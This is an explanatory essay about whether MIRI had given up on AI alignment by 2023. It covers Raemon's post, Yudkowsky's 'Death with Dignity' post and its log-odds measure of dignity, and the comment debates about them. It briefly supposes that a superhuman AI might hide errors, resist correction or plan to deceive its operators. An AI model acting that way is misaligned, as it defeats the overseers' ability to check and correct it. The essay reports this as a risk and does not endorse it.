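# Did MIRI give up? Raemon's 2023 post and the readings of "Death with Dignity"

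## MIRI before 2022 and the claim that Raemon disputed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit concerned with the risk that AI systems smarter than people will cause human extinction. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to the wiki entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. By early 2023, many people who followed the field believed that MIRI had given up. Raemon, who helps run the forum LessWrong, disputed this in a short post that February.

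MIRI's subject is alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The problem is much harder for more capable systems. People can correct a system as long as they can check its work, but one that outthinks its overseers might hide its errors or resist correction. A method of alignment would therefore have to work before anyone could safely test it on such a system.

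People in this field often state their outlook as a p(doom), meaning their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). The figures are imprecise because speakers often leave out the period they have in mind, or whether they assume that governments and companies carry on as now. A p(doom) is also only a forecast, so two people who both put it at 95% may act quite differently.

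Yudkowsky stayed on at MIRI as a research fellow, according to LessWrong's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*, an index of the forum's posts about the organisation. Nate Soares, a researcher there, became executive director in June 2015 and still held the post when Raemon wrote. The two set much of MIRI's research strategy, and MIRI was small, so readers easily took their mood for the state of the whole organisation.

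### Earlier changes of course

MIRI had dropped plans before, and nobody described that as giving up at the time. In its first years it hoped to help create a superhuman AI. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a project from that period to develop a programming language, Flare, for this purpose. From 2006 to 2012 MIRI ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which it then sold to Singularity University.

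MIRI then turned to mathematics. In December 2014 Soares posted an outline of its technical research agenda, a planned programme of mathematical or engineering work on alignment, as opposed to writing, outreach or policy work. The core of the agenda later became known as Agent Foundations, which is research on how idealised agents reason, decide and represent the world. One question is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Another is how an agent can have good grounds to trust a smarter successor whose individual reasoning steps it cannot predict.

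For a while, MIRI had another agenda alongside this one, on advanced machine learning systems. In June 2017, the researcher Jessica Taylor posted reasons for not working on it at the time.

### The 2017 push and the habit of not publishing

In 2017 MIRI began a new research push, which Soares described publicly in November 2018. It involved much more programming than Agent Foundations did, so MIRI recruited software engineers. One aim was to find new foundations for AI that would make systems understandable from the start, unlike neural networks, whose workings even their makers could not understand. MIRI continued Agent Foundations alongside this work.

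The 2018 update also set out a policy of "nondisclosed by default", under which staff would keep most new results inside MIRI unless they specifically decided to release one. MIRI was concerned that an insight into how minds work might help somebody build a dangerous system sooner. A MIRI employee confirmed that motive years later in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, after a reader asked for a list of projects with their costs and working hours. But the employee added that this secrecy was not why MIRI published no exhaustive list of its outputs and spending.

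Whatever its causes, the silence left outsiders with little to judge by. A research team that has run out of ideas and a team that is making progress in private both publish nothing. People on LessWrong began to ask about it. In October 2019 Rice posted a question on whether it had become harder to become a MIRI mathematician than in 2013, and in February 2021 another user asked whether MIRI was actually hiring. The fundraising appeals stopped as well: LessWrong lists at least one for every year from 2012 to 2019 and none for 2020, 2021 or 2022. (This last sign is weak. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, on the EA Forum's figures, and a charity with money in the bank has less reason to ask for more.)

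### "Largely failed", December 2020

MIRI ended its silence about its main project in its 2020 update, posted to LessWrong on 23 December that year. Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep putting their main efforts there. MIRI's leaders were looking for other plans that might still work.

Those two words were repeated more widely than the rest of the sentence, and on their own they sound like a verdict on MIRI's research in general. Soares was writing about one programme, and he judged it by asking where two people should spend their time. He did not announce the end of Agent Foundations or claim that every researcher on the 2017 programme had lost faith in it or would stop working on it.

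The update was still a serious admission. MIRI had put three years and much of its staff into this programme, had asked donors to support it largely on trust, and had no replacement ready. Readers who concluded that MIRI no longer knew what to do were roughly right, but the update gave them no reason to think that MIRI no longer wanted to do anything.

### "Incredibly grim", November 2021

The pessimism became more general eleven months later, in November 2021, when Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, published *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. According to its introduction, as reproduced in The Nonlinear Fund's audio series *The Nonlinear Library*, the text is an edited transcript of an online chat that Yudkowsky held with an invited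 group in early September 2021.

Yudkowsky told the group that "the present gameboard" looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". He was describing the prospects of everybody who worked on the problem, which went well beyond Soares's admission in December 2020 that one programme at one organisation had failed. MIRI had not always sounded this pessimistic. In August 2013 Peter Wildeford, then a regular writer on LessWrong, published a post titled "How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?", in which he complained that MIRI might be too hopeful.

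Yudkowsky's proposed response is easy to misread because he put it in terms of a miracle. In MIRI's usage, a miracle is a surprise that shows its model of the problem to be wrong in a favourable way. Yudkowsky's model implied that humanity would fail whatever plan it followed, so any hope lay in the model being wrong somewhere. Nobody could say in advance where, so people couldn't prepare for a particular miracle. They could still do work that would leave humanity better placed in the future Yudkowsky expected, such as doing sound research and building organisations able to act on good news. That work would also put them in a position to use a miracle if one came.

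This is an argument for continuing to work and for preparing for the world people really expect, not a more comfortable one. But Yudkowsky summed it up as trying to die with more dignity. The phrase recurred in the dialogues with other researchers that MIRI published over the following weeks. Anyone who remembered the phrase but forgot the argument would have taken him to mean nearly the opposite.

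Other researchers did not share the gloom, and some resented it. One commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* complained that only Yudkowsky and "a bunch of core MIRI people" thought prosaic alignment impossible. Prosaic alignment means aligning AI built with roughly today's machine learning methods, without first finding some deeper theory of intelligence. The commenter said that every other researcher they knew thought it possible, if perhaps very hard, including "MIRI people like Evan" (Evan Hubinger, who had joined in 2019). The commenter later added that these were impressions and frustrations more than facts, so the head count deserves little weight. The Hubinger example is more useful because it shows that even inside MIRI, not everyone shared Yudkowsky's view.

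On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky brought the phrase back in a LessWrong post, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" (the Death with Dignity post from here on). He opened it by declaring that humanity was not going to solve alignment. The post reached far more people than the earlier statements and became the text readers most often cited as proof that MIRI had given up.

### Raemon's post

Raemon is the user name of a LessWrong moderator who helps run the site and has organised events and projects for its community since 2011. Raemon did not speak for MIRI, but was a well-informed observer of it, though not a detached one, since MIRI created LessWrong and owns its domain name.

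"I don't think MIRI 'gave up'" appeared on 3 February 2023, ten months after the Death with Dignity post, and drew 64 comments. It disputed the belief that MIRI had given up, which Raemon had met among people who knew the field well. In the comments, Raemon described the aim as popping a bubble, an idea that "sure feels true" but stops making sense once a person thinks it through.

Raemon's case rests on MIRI's visible work. When one commenter cited MIRI's lack of visible activity, Raemon replied that MIRI had probably produced more public output in the past year than in the previous several. Raemon's examples were the dialogues published in 2021 and Yudkowsky's 2022 "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect alignment to fail. Raemon granted that most of this output told people why their plans would not work, but that was worth doing for anyone who shared MIRI's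 leaders' view of the danger. An organisation that had stopped caring about the outcome would have had little reason to look for flaws in other people's plans.

The examples are essays and conversations. They show that MIRI was still trying to influence how others worked on the problem, but not that it was still doing its own technical research. Raemon wrote that MIRI had "at least temporarily" given up on "personally executing on technical research agendas, or something like that". This is a large concession from the person defending MIRI, and its wording is ambiguous. "Personally" suggests that Raemon meant Yudkowsky and Soares, but the subject of the sentence is MIRI, which would make it a very different claim. MIRI's own staff objected to the sentence for this reason.

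After publication, Raemon removed the word "obviously" from the title, where it had been softened by "IMO" (in my opinion) and a question mark. At least one MIRI employee thought the word was justified, and Raemon agreed that the point had felt obvious, but gave two reasons for removing it. First, people use "obviously" as a "rhetorical bludgeon", a habit that Raemon disliked in others and felt worse about on noticing it at the top of the post. Second, some smart, thoughtful people seemed to sincerely mean something else by "giving up", although Raemon still suspected that something was off in how they had reached their conclusion.

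The second reason matters because, if thoughtful people meant different things by the phrase, some of the disagreement was about words, and a list of MIRI's activities could not settle that part.

### Four things "gave up" can mean

The phrase covers at least four separate claims about MIRI:

- (a) MIRI no longer tries to reduce the risk from AI.
- (b) MIRI as an organisation has stopped doing technical alignment research.
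- (c) MIRI's leaders no longer do such research themselves.
- (d) MIRI no longer expects to succeed.

Claim (a) is the ordinary meaning and the damaging one, and it is what a donor or job applicant would want to know about first. None of the other claims implies it. Claim (d) can hold without (a), since a doctor may treat a patient who will probably die. So can (b), because an organisation can close its laboratory and put all its resources into persuading governments.

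The statements of 2020 and 2021 support different claims. Soares's "largely failed" is evidence for (c), at least for the 2017 push, because he explained the failure in terms of where he and Yudkowsky would put their own efforts. Yudkowsky's "incredibly grim" is evidence for (d), but it came with advice on what to work on, which is evidence against (a). Neither man stated (b), though a reader could infer it by treating the two leaders as the whole of MIRI or by taking the lack of publications for a lack of research.

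Claims (b) and (d) are also matters of degree. Whether (b) is true depends on how much research counts. A few mathematicians continuing to work while the leadership focuses elsewhere is more than nothing, but much less than the 2017 programme. For (d), confidence can fall from "medium" to "slim" or from "slim" to "none". Both count as losing hope, but further work becomes pointless only at "none", and Yudkowsky's talk of preparing for a miracle presupposes that the chance is above zero.

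## What the Death with Dignity post says and how readers took it

In the Death with Dignity post, Yudkowsky defines dignity as an improvement in humanity's odds of survival, so his advice to die with dignity is advice to keep trying to survive. But the definition comes after the summary at the top, where he writes that humanity isn't going to solve alignment or even try very hard, and that since "survival is unattainable" people should work on helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. A reader who stopped there would reasonably conclude that he had given up, and that MIRI, which is named in the title, had too.

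### The argument

Yudkowsky is pessimistic because he expects a leading AI company to carry on even after a warning that its system might be dangerous. At best, he thinks, Chris Olah's research into the inner workings of neural networks might let somebody at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, warn that a system in training was possibly planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know, because being able to detect a bad plan isn't enough to build a system without one. The warning would be uncertain and rivals would be close behind, so the managers would carry on. Even if DeepMind and its competitor Anthropic both held back, Yudkowsky predicts, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

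These are assertions more than arguments. Yudkowsky dismisses the work of Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, in one sentence. He published his detailed case for pessimism only later, in "AGI Ruin". Most of the post is about how to stay motivated if the pessimism is right.

Yudkowsky worries that the usual reason for working on a problem stops motivating people when the chance of success is tiny. Doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". So he suggests aiming for a more dignified end, which people can achieve. It would be more dignified if an AI company's managers ignored a clear warning than if somebody tried to produce a warning and failed, but even a failed attempt would be better than none.

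He then admits that the "real subtext" is his November 2021 argument that such work would also prepare people for a miracle. He warns readers not to count on one, since surprises are usually unpleasant. If an engineer misunderstands rocketry, for example, the rocket blows up sooner rather than landing on target with half its fuel left.

### Dignity in bits

Yudkowsky measures dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log odds are their logarithm. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so gaining one bit of dignity means doubling the odds.

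| Chance of survival | Odds | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 1:999 to 1:499 | 1.0 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 1:1 to 2:1 | 1.0 |
| 40% to 80% | 2:3 to 4:1 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% to 50% | 1:999 to 1:1 | 10.0 |

When the chance of survival is tiny, doubling it also roughly doubles the odds, which is why Yudkowsky can say that a project taking humanity "from 0% to 0%" adds one bit. At higher chances the two measures differ, so going from 40% to 80% doubles the chance but multiplies the odds by six. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% is far smaller in percentage points than a move from 50% to 66.7%, but both are worth about one bit because each roughly doubles the odds.

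Bits also add up. If humanity's chance of survival starts at 0.1%, ten projects that each added one bit, by doubling the odds, would bring it to about even. Yudkowsky agrees that enough bits would mean humanity survives, but he tells readers not to get their hopes up, because he expects only a few such projects and a good deal of bad news.

The same arithmetic shows that Yudkowsky's "0%" can't be literal. At p = 0 the odds are zero, and zero has no finite logarithm, so no project could add a bit. He must have been rounding, but readers couldn't tell how far. Bensinger told a puzzled commenter that the zero was obviously not literal, and that he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion. Bensinger's own estimate was well above one in 100,000, but he didn't rule out that Yudkowsky's was that low. Raemon, who would defend MIRI ten months later, thought "obviously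 not literal" was too strong, and had no idea whether Yudkowsky meant something like 0.1 or 0.00000001. The amount of rounding makes a large practical difference, since 0.1% is ten bits short of even odds and one in 100,000 is about seventeen.

Somebody who treated the measure as a final goal would sometimes turn down a better chance of survival. One commenter compared a fixed 0.5% chance of survival with a coin flip between 0.1% and 1%. The coin flip gives a 0.55% chance overall, so anybody who simply wants humanity to survive should take it. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so somebody who maximised expected bits would refuse it. One reply, which another reader thought belonged in the post itself, was that people should care about the plain probability in the long run and use log odds as a short-term guide while the probability is very low. On this reading,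 survival is still the goal, and dignity measures progress towards it. A gambler who expects many more bets does something similar by staking only a fraction of the bankroll on each.

Christiano liked the measure despite the post's verdict on his own work. He disagreed with most of the factual claims and disliked most of the wording, but he thought that bits would help people with very different forecasts talk to each other. His example was a research breakthrough that cuts his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. In log odds of survival, the breakthrough is worth about 1.2 bits to Christiano and 1.0 to Yudkowsky, even though the second change sounds trivial as a percentage. They could therefore agree that it was worth a lot and disagree only about how high the risk was to begin with.

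### Fighting on and trying less hard

Yudkowsky anticipated the "giving up" reading. The first question in the post's Q&A is whether dying with dignity means accepting certain death and not fighting a hopeless battle. He answers "Don't be ridiculous" and asks how that would increase the log odds of Earth's survival.

Much of the rest of the post is advice on choosing between plans. Yudkowsky imagines someone whose clever scheme works only if something unlikely is true. This person reasons that everyone is dead otherwise, so assuming it does no harm. Yudkowsky objects that people never stop at one such assumption. They assume away each new unpleasant fact, and the probabilities multiply. Three assumptions with a one-in-ten chance each leave the planner preparing for a world with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. The scheme also takes resources from people preparing for the world they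 expect. He also rules out lying to the public to keep it calm or to raise money, because if good people lied, nobody could rely on their word when a real opportunity came and they needed to coordinate.

Yudkowsky applied the same standard in the comments. A user called rank-biserial suggested desperate measures to buy time, such as mass propaganda and halting the world's semiconductor supply chains. Yudkowsky asked how likely these were to work, and rank-biserial conceded that the odds were low. Yudkowsky replied that such schemes would only damage the reputations of people gathering resources and watching for a miracle. He was more receptive to enhancing human intelligence, and favoured starting on it even though he doubted there was time.

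These passages are direct evidence that Yudkowsky had not stopped trying to reduce the risk and did not want others to stop, though he had slowed down. In the answer that begins "Don't be ridiculous", he writes that he fought hardest when humanity's chances seemed to be around 50%, and that he borrowed against his own future and burned himself out to some degree in doing so. He was now taking some time partly off and "trying a little less hard".

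Yudkowsky, MIRI's most prominent researcher, had said publicly that he was working less. He says that someone who can't work flat out forever should save that effort for when the chance of survival is near 50%. One bit of progress adds about 17 percentage points to the chance if it starts at 50%, but only a tenth of a point if it starts at 0.1%. Even given this reasoning, readers who took his statement for a partial retreat were reading him correctly. They were wrong only if they assumed that what was true of him was true of all of MIRI.

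The passage about MIRI itself also invites the gloomier reading, because it sounds like an obituary. Yudkowsky writes that MIRI's people aren't sad to have tried, since somebody had to make a serious attempt in case that was all it took. He calls theirs the only attempt anyone would ever make at the real problems. Although the post is supposed to announce a strategy, it contains very little about what MIRI's staff would do next and includes no projects, budget or change in staffing. It is therefore very weak evidence on whether MIRI had stopped doing technical research, and readers who concluded that it had were making their own inference.

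### The date

Yudkowsky published the post on 1 April under a mock announcement. At the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", then revises this, calling the post a preview of what he might have to say later if things really became that desperate. Asked which version to believe, he tells the questioner to decide by working out what is true. He adds that people persuaded by serious experts who put AGI thirty years away will probably be happier, and less disruptive, if they go on believing it.

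Just before this exchange, Yudkowsky asks whether frank talk of doom might drive some people to do something foolish. He decides to speak plainly anyway, but to give such people "an easy line of retreat". The joke provides that retreat, because anyone who couldn't bear the message could treat it as a prank.

Some readers thought this too clever. One said that the last answer would count as a lie if Yudkowsky already believed things were desperate, because he seems to drop the joke there but says something milder than he means. Another thought it unkind to mix sarcasm and sincerity on such a subject, and had heard from three people who lost most of a day trying to put the post out of their minds.

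Readers who had followed Yudkowsky closely had less trouble telling how serious the post was. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, landfish (2022) reported hearing him say basically all of it on other days of the year, and pointed to how often he had used the phrase in the dialogues of late 2021. landfish thought "MIRI announces" might be a joke but most of the content was serious. Bensinger reached a similar conclusion in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. If they are right, the joke is mainly in the title, the only place where the post presents "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's strategy rather than Yudkowsky's advice.

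### Objections to the phrase

The post drew more than 540 comments. In one of the most discussed, a user called AI_WAIFU wrote that "on an emotional level" helping humanity die with dignity was "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds or the best course of action. AI_WAIFU would not fight as hard for that goal as for a wonderful future, and expected the attitude to produce "ineffective doomerism" in others. AI_WAIFU ended by resolving to make a plan and get to work.

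AI_WAIFU's comment is an early, narrower version of the reading that Raemon later disputed. AI_WAIFU objected to what the phrase "death with dignity" would do to people who adopted it, but did not claim that Yudkowsky or MIRI had stopped working. A precise definition of dignity in bits doesn't answer this objection, because people respond to the ordinary meaning of words. Another commenter, RHollerith, saw no sign that Yudkowsky had stopped trying or was telling others to stop, except perhaps in the closing exchange about April Fool's Day.

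Bensinger loved both the post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought Yudkowsky's attitude guarded against losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU's against losing motivation. Because people's minds differ, he advised readers to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them, and he would not have recommended Yudkowsky's to everyone. This is sensible advice for individuals, but it doesn't help someone addressing a mass audience, because everyone hears the same words.

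landfish tried to keep the strategy and replace the slogan. A player who is losing at the card game *Magic: The Gathering* can try to limit the damage, which usually just means losing more slowly, or can "play to their outs". That means working out which lucky draws would still win the game and playing so as to be ready for one of them. landfish thought this strategy identical to Yudkowsky's but much more motivating, because the player is still trying to win. An internet search for "dying with dignity", by contrast, turned up terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives.

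The analogy's weakness is that card players know what is in their deck. Several commenters objected that nobody knows humanity's outs, and that people who think they do may wreck opportunities they haven't noticed. One imagined a hundred people each playing to a different out and getting in each other's way. landfish agreed that the outs were unknown and replied that people should therefore start by looking for them. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky's use of the word "dignity" on practical grounds. If every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at 0%, a person can't rank plans by that chance, but may still be able to sense that one is more dignified than another.

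Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is widely read in the same community, had mixed feelings about the phrase. In *Dying Outside, Part 2*, by Finney, More and Alexander, a speech for a winter solstice gathering, apparently in 2022, he says that he hates the framing and officially thinks humanity's chances are pretty good, but that the phrase "sure does have a way of clearing the mind". The speech is about Hal Finney, a programmer with the paralysing disease ALS. Near the end of his life Finney could move little more than his eyes, but he still wrote software with an eye tracker, at perhaps a fiftieth of his old speed. In Alexander's telling, he hoped for a miracle but didn't depend on one. That is close to what Yudkowsky was recommending, and it shows that even in the literal sense, "dying with dignity" can include continuing to work.

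### Morale

Readers reported opposite effects. One said the post had brought them to tears, and another said they were going drinking. A user, Mawrak, found it full of despair and wondered whether to give up on everything except pleasure. Another user, landfish, had spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail.

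The clearest example of the post discouraging alignment work came from joraine, a computer science student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was choosing a career alongside two friends. The post had persuaded two of the three, including joraine, not to work on alignment. They reasoned that if Yudkowsky was right, trying was hopeless, so the only hope was that he was wrong and the problem was easy or not real. Replies correctly pointed out that the post warns against this kind of reasoning, in which people assume a convenient fact because the alternative is too bleak.

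Other readers, by contrast, took the post as a reason to act. A user, P., wrote that the post, together with a report on alignment that had seemed unworkable, had made it clear that nobody knew what to do, and "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment". P. set aside four days to see whether any progress was possible. Another reader, Aditya, decided not to leave the problem to the experts, and a third spoke of a radical life change. About a year later, a commenter guessed that most of the people who had entered the field since April 2022 had done so mainly because of this post, and that many of them had previously assumed MIRI had the problem under control. Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, thought that quite unlikely. Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, wouldn't vouch for "most" but said that newcomers cited this post to him more often than any other.

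So for some readers, the news that MIRI had failed was a reason to enter the field. We can't tell from the comments how many readers reacted this way compared with how many lost heart, because people choose whether to write on LessWrong, and anyone who left the field in despair had little reason to stay and report it. Habryka's impression has the same bias, since he was meeting newcomers and not the people who stayed away.

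The votes are no better a guide to how readers took the post. One reader said its high score made them feel they were going crazy and asked people why they had upvoted it. The answers had little in common. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who put the chance of success at about 30%, disagreed with Yudkowsky but wanted people to state their beliefs openly. Another reader wished they could give him a hug. A third had read a private draft of his arguments and valued it highly, but called the post a rant and wasn't sure it did more good than harm.

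### Candour and public relations

Readers most often defended the post as an attempt to speak plainly, and Yudkowsky defends it the same way. He writes that he had tried for a while to follow the rule of not panicking people and that it hadn't particularly worked. He saw little reason to stay quiet if there was no good plan left for a panic to disrupt.

Critics answered that outsiders don't reward this kind of honesty. One described a brother who ignored AI risk because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cult-like following, and another thought that a community serious about saving the world would hire public relations staff. Defenders replied that far fewer people would have heard of the danger without Yudkowsky, and that professional public relations puts a filter between what people believe and what they say. Both sides had a point, partly because they had different audiences in mind.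 Yudkowsky was very good at convincing a certain kind of reader, but the critics were concerned with how he came across to everyone else.

Deco, a later newcomer, found the post by searching the web for LessWrong's writing on AI risk and clicking on the most sensational title in a list of posts. Deco suspected that most people who arrived that way would read only the title or the summary. Those two parts most strongly suggest that MIRI had given up, and neither contains the definition of dignity.

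## What MIRI staff and others said in the comments

In the first week of April 2022, a reader asked what the Death with Dignity post meant for MIRI. Bensinger answered in a comment endorsed by Yudkowsky and Soares. Their endorsement gives it unusual weight, because Bensinger rarely had the two leaders review his comments, and he notes on his forum profile that they give his own views unless he indicates otherwise.

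### Five readings of the title

Bensinger thought the title made little sense as the name of a strategy, since a high p(doom) is a belief and "death with dignity" is a way of staying motivated. He listed five things it might mean and marked each true or false.

He accepted only the claim that a plurality of MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chance of success was very low, and that MIRI would continue to make decisions accordingly. He rejected the other four: that everyone on the research team put the chance below about 5%, that staff would have to think in terms of death with dignity, that MIRI had given up on reducing existential risk from AI, and that it was committing so firmly to pessimism that good news couldn't change its mind. He marked the last two "False, obviously".

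Bensinger therefore denied claim (a), that MIRI no longer tries to reduce the risk, and came close to accepting (d), that it no longer expects to succeed. He didn't directly say whether MIRI or its leaders had stopped technical research. He did say that researchers chose their own directions without needing approval from Yudkowsky or Soares, so the leaders' pessimism needn't have stopped anyone else's work. But he also guessed that Yudkowsky wrote the post partly because he and Soares had become less sure which actions would best reduce the risk, and had come to put more hope in candid discussion across the field.

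The gloom was not new, and in Soares's case, at least, it had not prevented research. In 2014, the year he posted MIRI's technical research agenda, he gave humanity only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI, according to a *Financial Times* paraphrase that Bensinger cited. His estimate later rose above 10%, after a conference in Puerto Rico where some key people impressed him, but fell again when the political situation worsened and he decided that those people weren't so capable after all.

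### What five researchers had answered

To show that the research team didn't all think alike, Bensinger cited a survey he had run in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risk from AI, and 44 replied (Bensinger 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). The question he cited asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The five MIRI respondents answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The median for all respondents was 30%.

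Five answers are enough to refute a claim about everyone. The three lowest leave a 30% to 34% chance of avoiding this kind of failure. Other failures could still happen, but they would have to eliminate nearly all of that chance to bring those three people below 5%. The other two answers leave 4% and 2%, as pessimistic as any reader of the Death with Dignity post could have supposed. The most and least hopeful answers were about 4.7 bits apart in log odds.

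The survey can't show what MIRI's researchers typically thought. Seventeen of the recipients worked at MIRI, and most of them either didn't reply or didn't name their employer. Bensinger warned that the sample might lean heavily either way. The survey was also eleven months old by April 2022, though he doubted the range of views had changed much. The wording mattered too, since one respondent, not necessarily from MIRI, answered 50% but said a narrower reading of the question would give something like 15%.

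### The questioner's reply

The questioner thanked Bensinger but thought MIRI's own messages had caused the confusion. "Death with Dignity" joked about which of its parts were jokes. The dialogues of late 2021 had left the impression that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer believed in MIRI's recent work and had no new direction. They were also so long that Scott Alexander had summarised only one. A sizeable minority of readers therefore found it plausible that MIRI's strategy was incoherent for the time being. The questioner thought MIRI could have avoided a lot of trouble by publishing Bensinger's main points months earlier.

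Bensinger replied that MIRI had said similar things in public several times and that people had read different things. He preferred to share too much and answer questions afterwards, but agreed that MIRI was overdue for a post collecting its views on strategy. He also objected to holding pessimistic forecasts to a higher standard than optimistic ones. The questioner had complained that Yudkowsky announced an extreme forecast without explaining the reasoning or what had changed his mind, and had not asked for a higher standard for pessimistic forecasts.

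The questioner made the stronger argument in this exchange. They conceded that many of the alarmed readers had not read the posts in full, but an organisation that scatters its position across long transcripts and comment threads should expect that.

The questioner also asked what other researchers should do if Yudkowsky thought their approaches would fail too. Should they stop, or come and work for MIRI? Some felt they had been "hung out to dry". Bensinger recommended new approaches to alignment, especially ways of understanding what happens inside machine learning models. He also suggested building teams that could take advantage of a miracle. For example, Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, could become world-class at running experiments before anyone knew which experiments would matter. His advice was for the whole field and included little about what MIRI's own researchers were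 doing.

### What MIRI was still working on

That question came up again in February 2023, under Raemon's post. One critic partly blamed the "gave up" reading on MIRI's lack of visible activity over the previous few years. After Raemon had pointed to the essays and dialogues, a MIRI employee added a list of other work from the past couple of years, which the employee said was incomplete:

- a "surviving branch" of the 2017 research programme, with three full-time staff
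- Agent Foundations research by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, with retreats and workshops, one of them only two weeks earlier
- the Visible Thoughts Project, which paid people to write long interactive stories annotated with the reasoning behind them, as training data for AI, and had produced two complete runs of 1,000 steps each
- help for AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course and effects of AI
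- probably some or all of the funding for another researcher, Vivek

MIRI had also funded Vanessa Kosoy's research for several years. That work came out of the 2017 programme and then moved in a somewhat different direction.

The employee had an interest in making MIRI look busy, but the list doesn't read like advertising. The employee admits that the Visible Thoughts Project was not very efficient, claims mostly logistical credit for AI Impacts, and is openly unsure about Vivek's funding. Outsiders could check some items, such as the workshops. The best evidence that the 2017 programme hadn't ended altogether is its surviving branch, but outsiders couldn't easily check that because MIRI had kept most of the programme's results private. Even if the employee's account is accurate, only three people remained on an effort that had once occupied much of the staff.

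The critic agreed that the reply was fair and praised the recent writing, especially Soares's, but said the impression dated from 2017 to 2021, before most of that writing appeared. The critic had also been thinking of direct alignment work, and MIRI seemed to have produced far more of that between 2013 and 2016. Because MIRI was so small, the critic thought of its output as the work of individuals, and saw the dialogues more as "Eliezer yells at people" than as an organisation's publication. On this view, people had good reason to suspect that MIRI was giving up long before the Death with Dignity post.

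A former employee, who had left before the COVID-19 pandemic, was less sure. They said MIRI had certainly withdrawn from collaboration to concentrate on research, and that Yudkowsky had lost a year or so of intellectual output to a health experiment. But they had helped with several attempts to recruit researchers until around the start of the pandemic. They had less reason to protect MIRI, but by their own account were much less in touch with it in 2020 and 2021, when its leaders lost hope in the 2017 programme.

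In another comment, someone at MIRI said it had prioritized communications until about 2013, a mix of communications and research until 2016, research from 2017 to 2020, and communications again from 2021. The commenter called this breakdown very crude and expected some colleagues to describe things quite differently. In a 2024 account of its strategy, MIRI also described a period of talking with other people who worked on the risk and writing up its background views.

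The same commenter said that MIRI had written up more research between 2013 and 2016 but hadn't necessarily done more. If so, the amount MIRI published was a poor measure of how much research it did. The two may even have moved in opposite directions, since MIRI published little while research was its priority and much more after it had turned to communications. This weakens the critic's inference from the years with few publications.

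Another reader doubted the value of MIRI's continuing work. The reader considered Arbital, a website for explaining difficult subjects, to be MIRI's last big output, and thought lightly edited conversations hardly counted as research. The reader found Garrabrant's mathematics impressive but saw little connection to machine learning, and compared it to twentieth-century work on formal logic, which people had expected to matter greatly for AI but which, in the reader's view, had not.

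One commenter replied that Garrabrant's recent work would help with shard theory, which treats a trained system's values as many competing influences, and would matter far more if machine learning alone didn't lead to AGI. Another defended logic as a great help to a model once its uncertainty is low enough for logic to apply. Somebody asked for an example of a modern model that used hard-coded logical rules, but the answer came by private message, so other readers couldn't judge it. The objection is about whether MIRI had chosen the right research, which is a separate question from whether it had given up.

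### Who had stopped doing technical research

Raemon had conceded that MIRI had "at least temporarily" given up on carrying out technical research agendas itself. One commenter accepted this and asked whether it was wise. If someone eventually has the insight that makes alignment possible, the commenter argued, people will have to turn it quickly into mathematics, then designs for AI systems, and finally code. Technical skill disappears if nobody uses it, and staff turnover can make an organisation lose it much faster than a whole society would. The commenter thought MIRI should keep doing some research just to stay in practice.

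The commenter thought there was plenty left to do, since nobody had written a practical program for something like updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing its evidence. As far as the commenter could recall, such theories couldn't even solve the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses.

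Duncan, who gave operational support to one of MIRI's research teams, replied that Agent Foundations research had "stuttered" when the team went remote and its membership changed but had never stopped, and that at least one other team had also worked continuously since 2017. This only partly answers the worry about skills, because Agent Foundations is mathematics, while the chain of work the commenter described ended in code, and only three people remained on the more code-heavy 2017 programme.

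Duncan then suggested Raemon meant that, if asked whether they regularly spent working hours on a direct technical research agenda, Soares and Yudkowsky would both have said yes in 2020 but no in 2023.

A colleague agreed with Duncan that Raemon's sentence was false as a statement about MIRI, but said it was true that Soares and Yudkowsky saw no technical agenda promising enough to focus on themselves or to make "an overriding priority" for the organisation. So staff rejected (b), that MIRI had stopped doing technical alignment research, but accepted (c), that its leaders no longer did such research themselves. They also accepted the intermediate claim that MIRI's leaders no longer wanted to organise it around any particular line of research.

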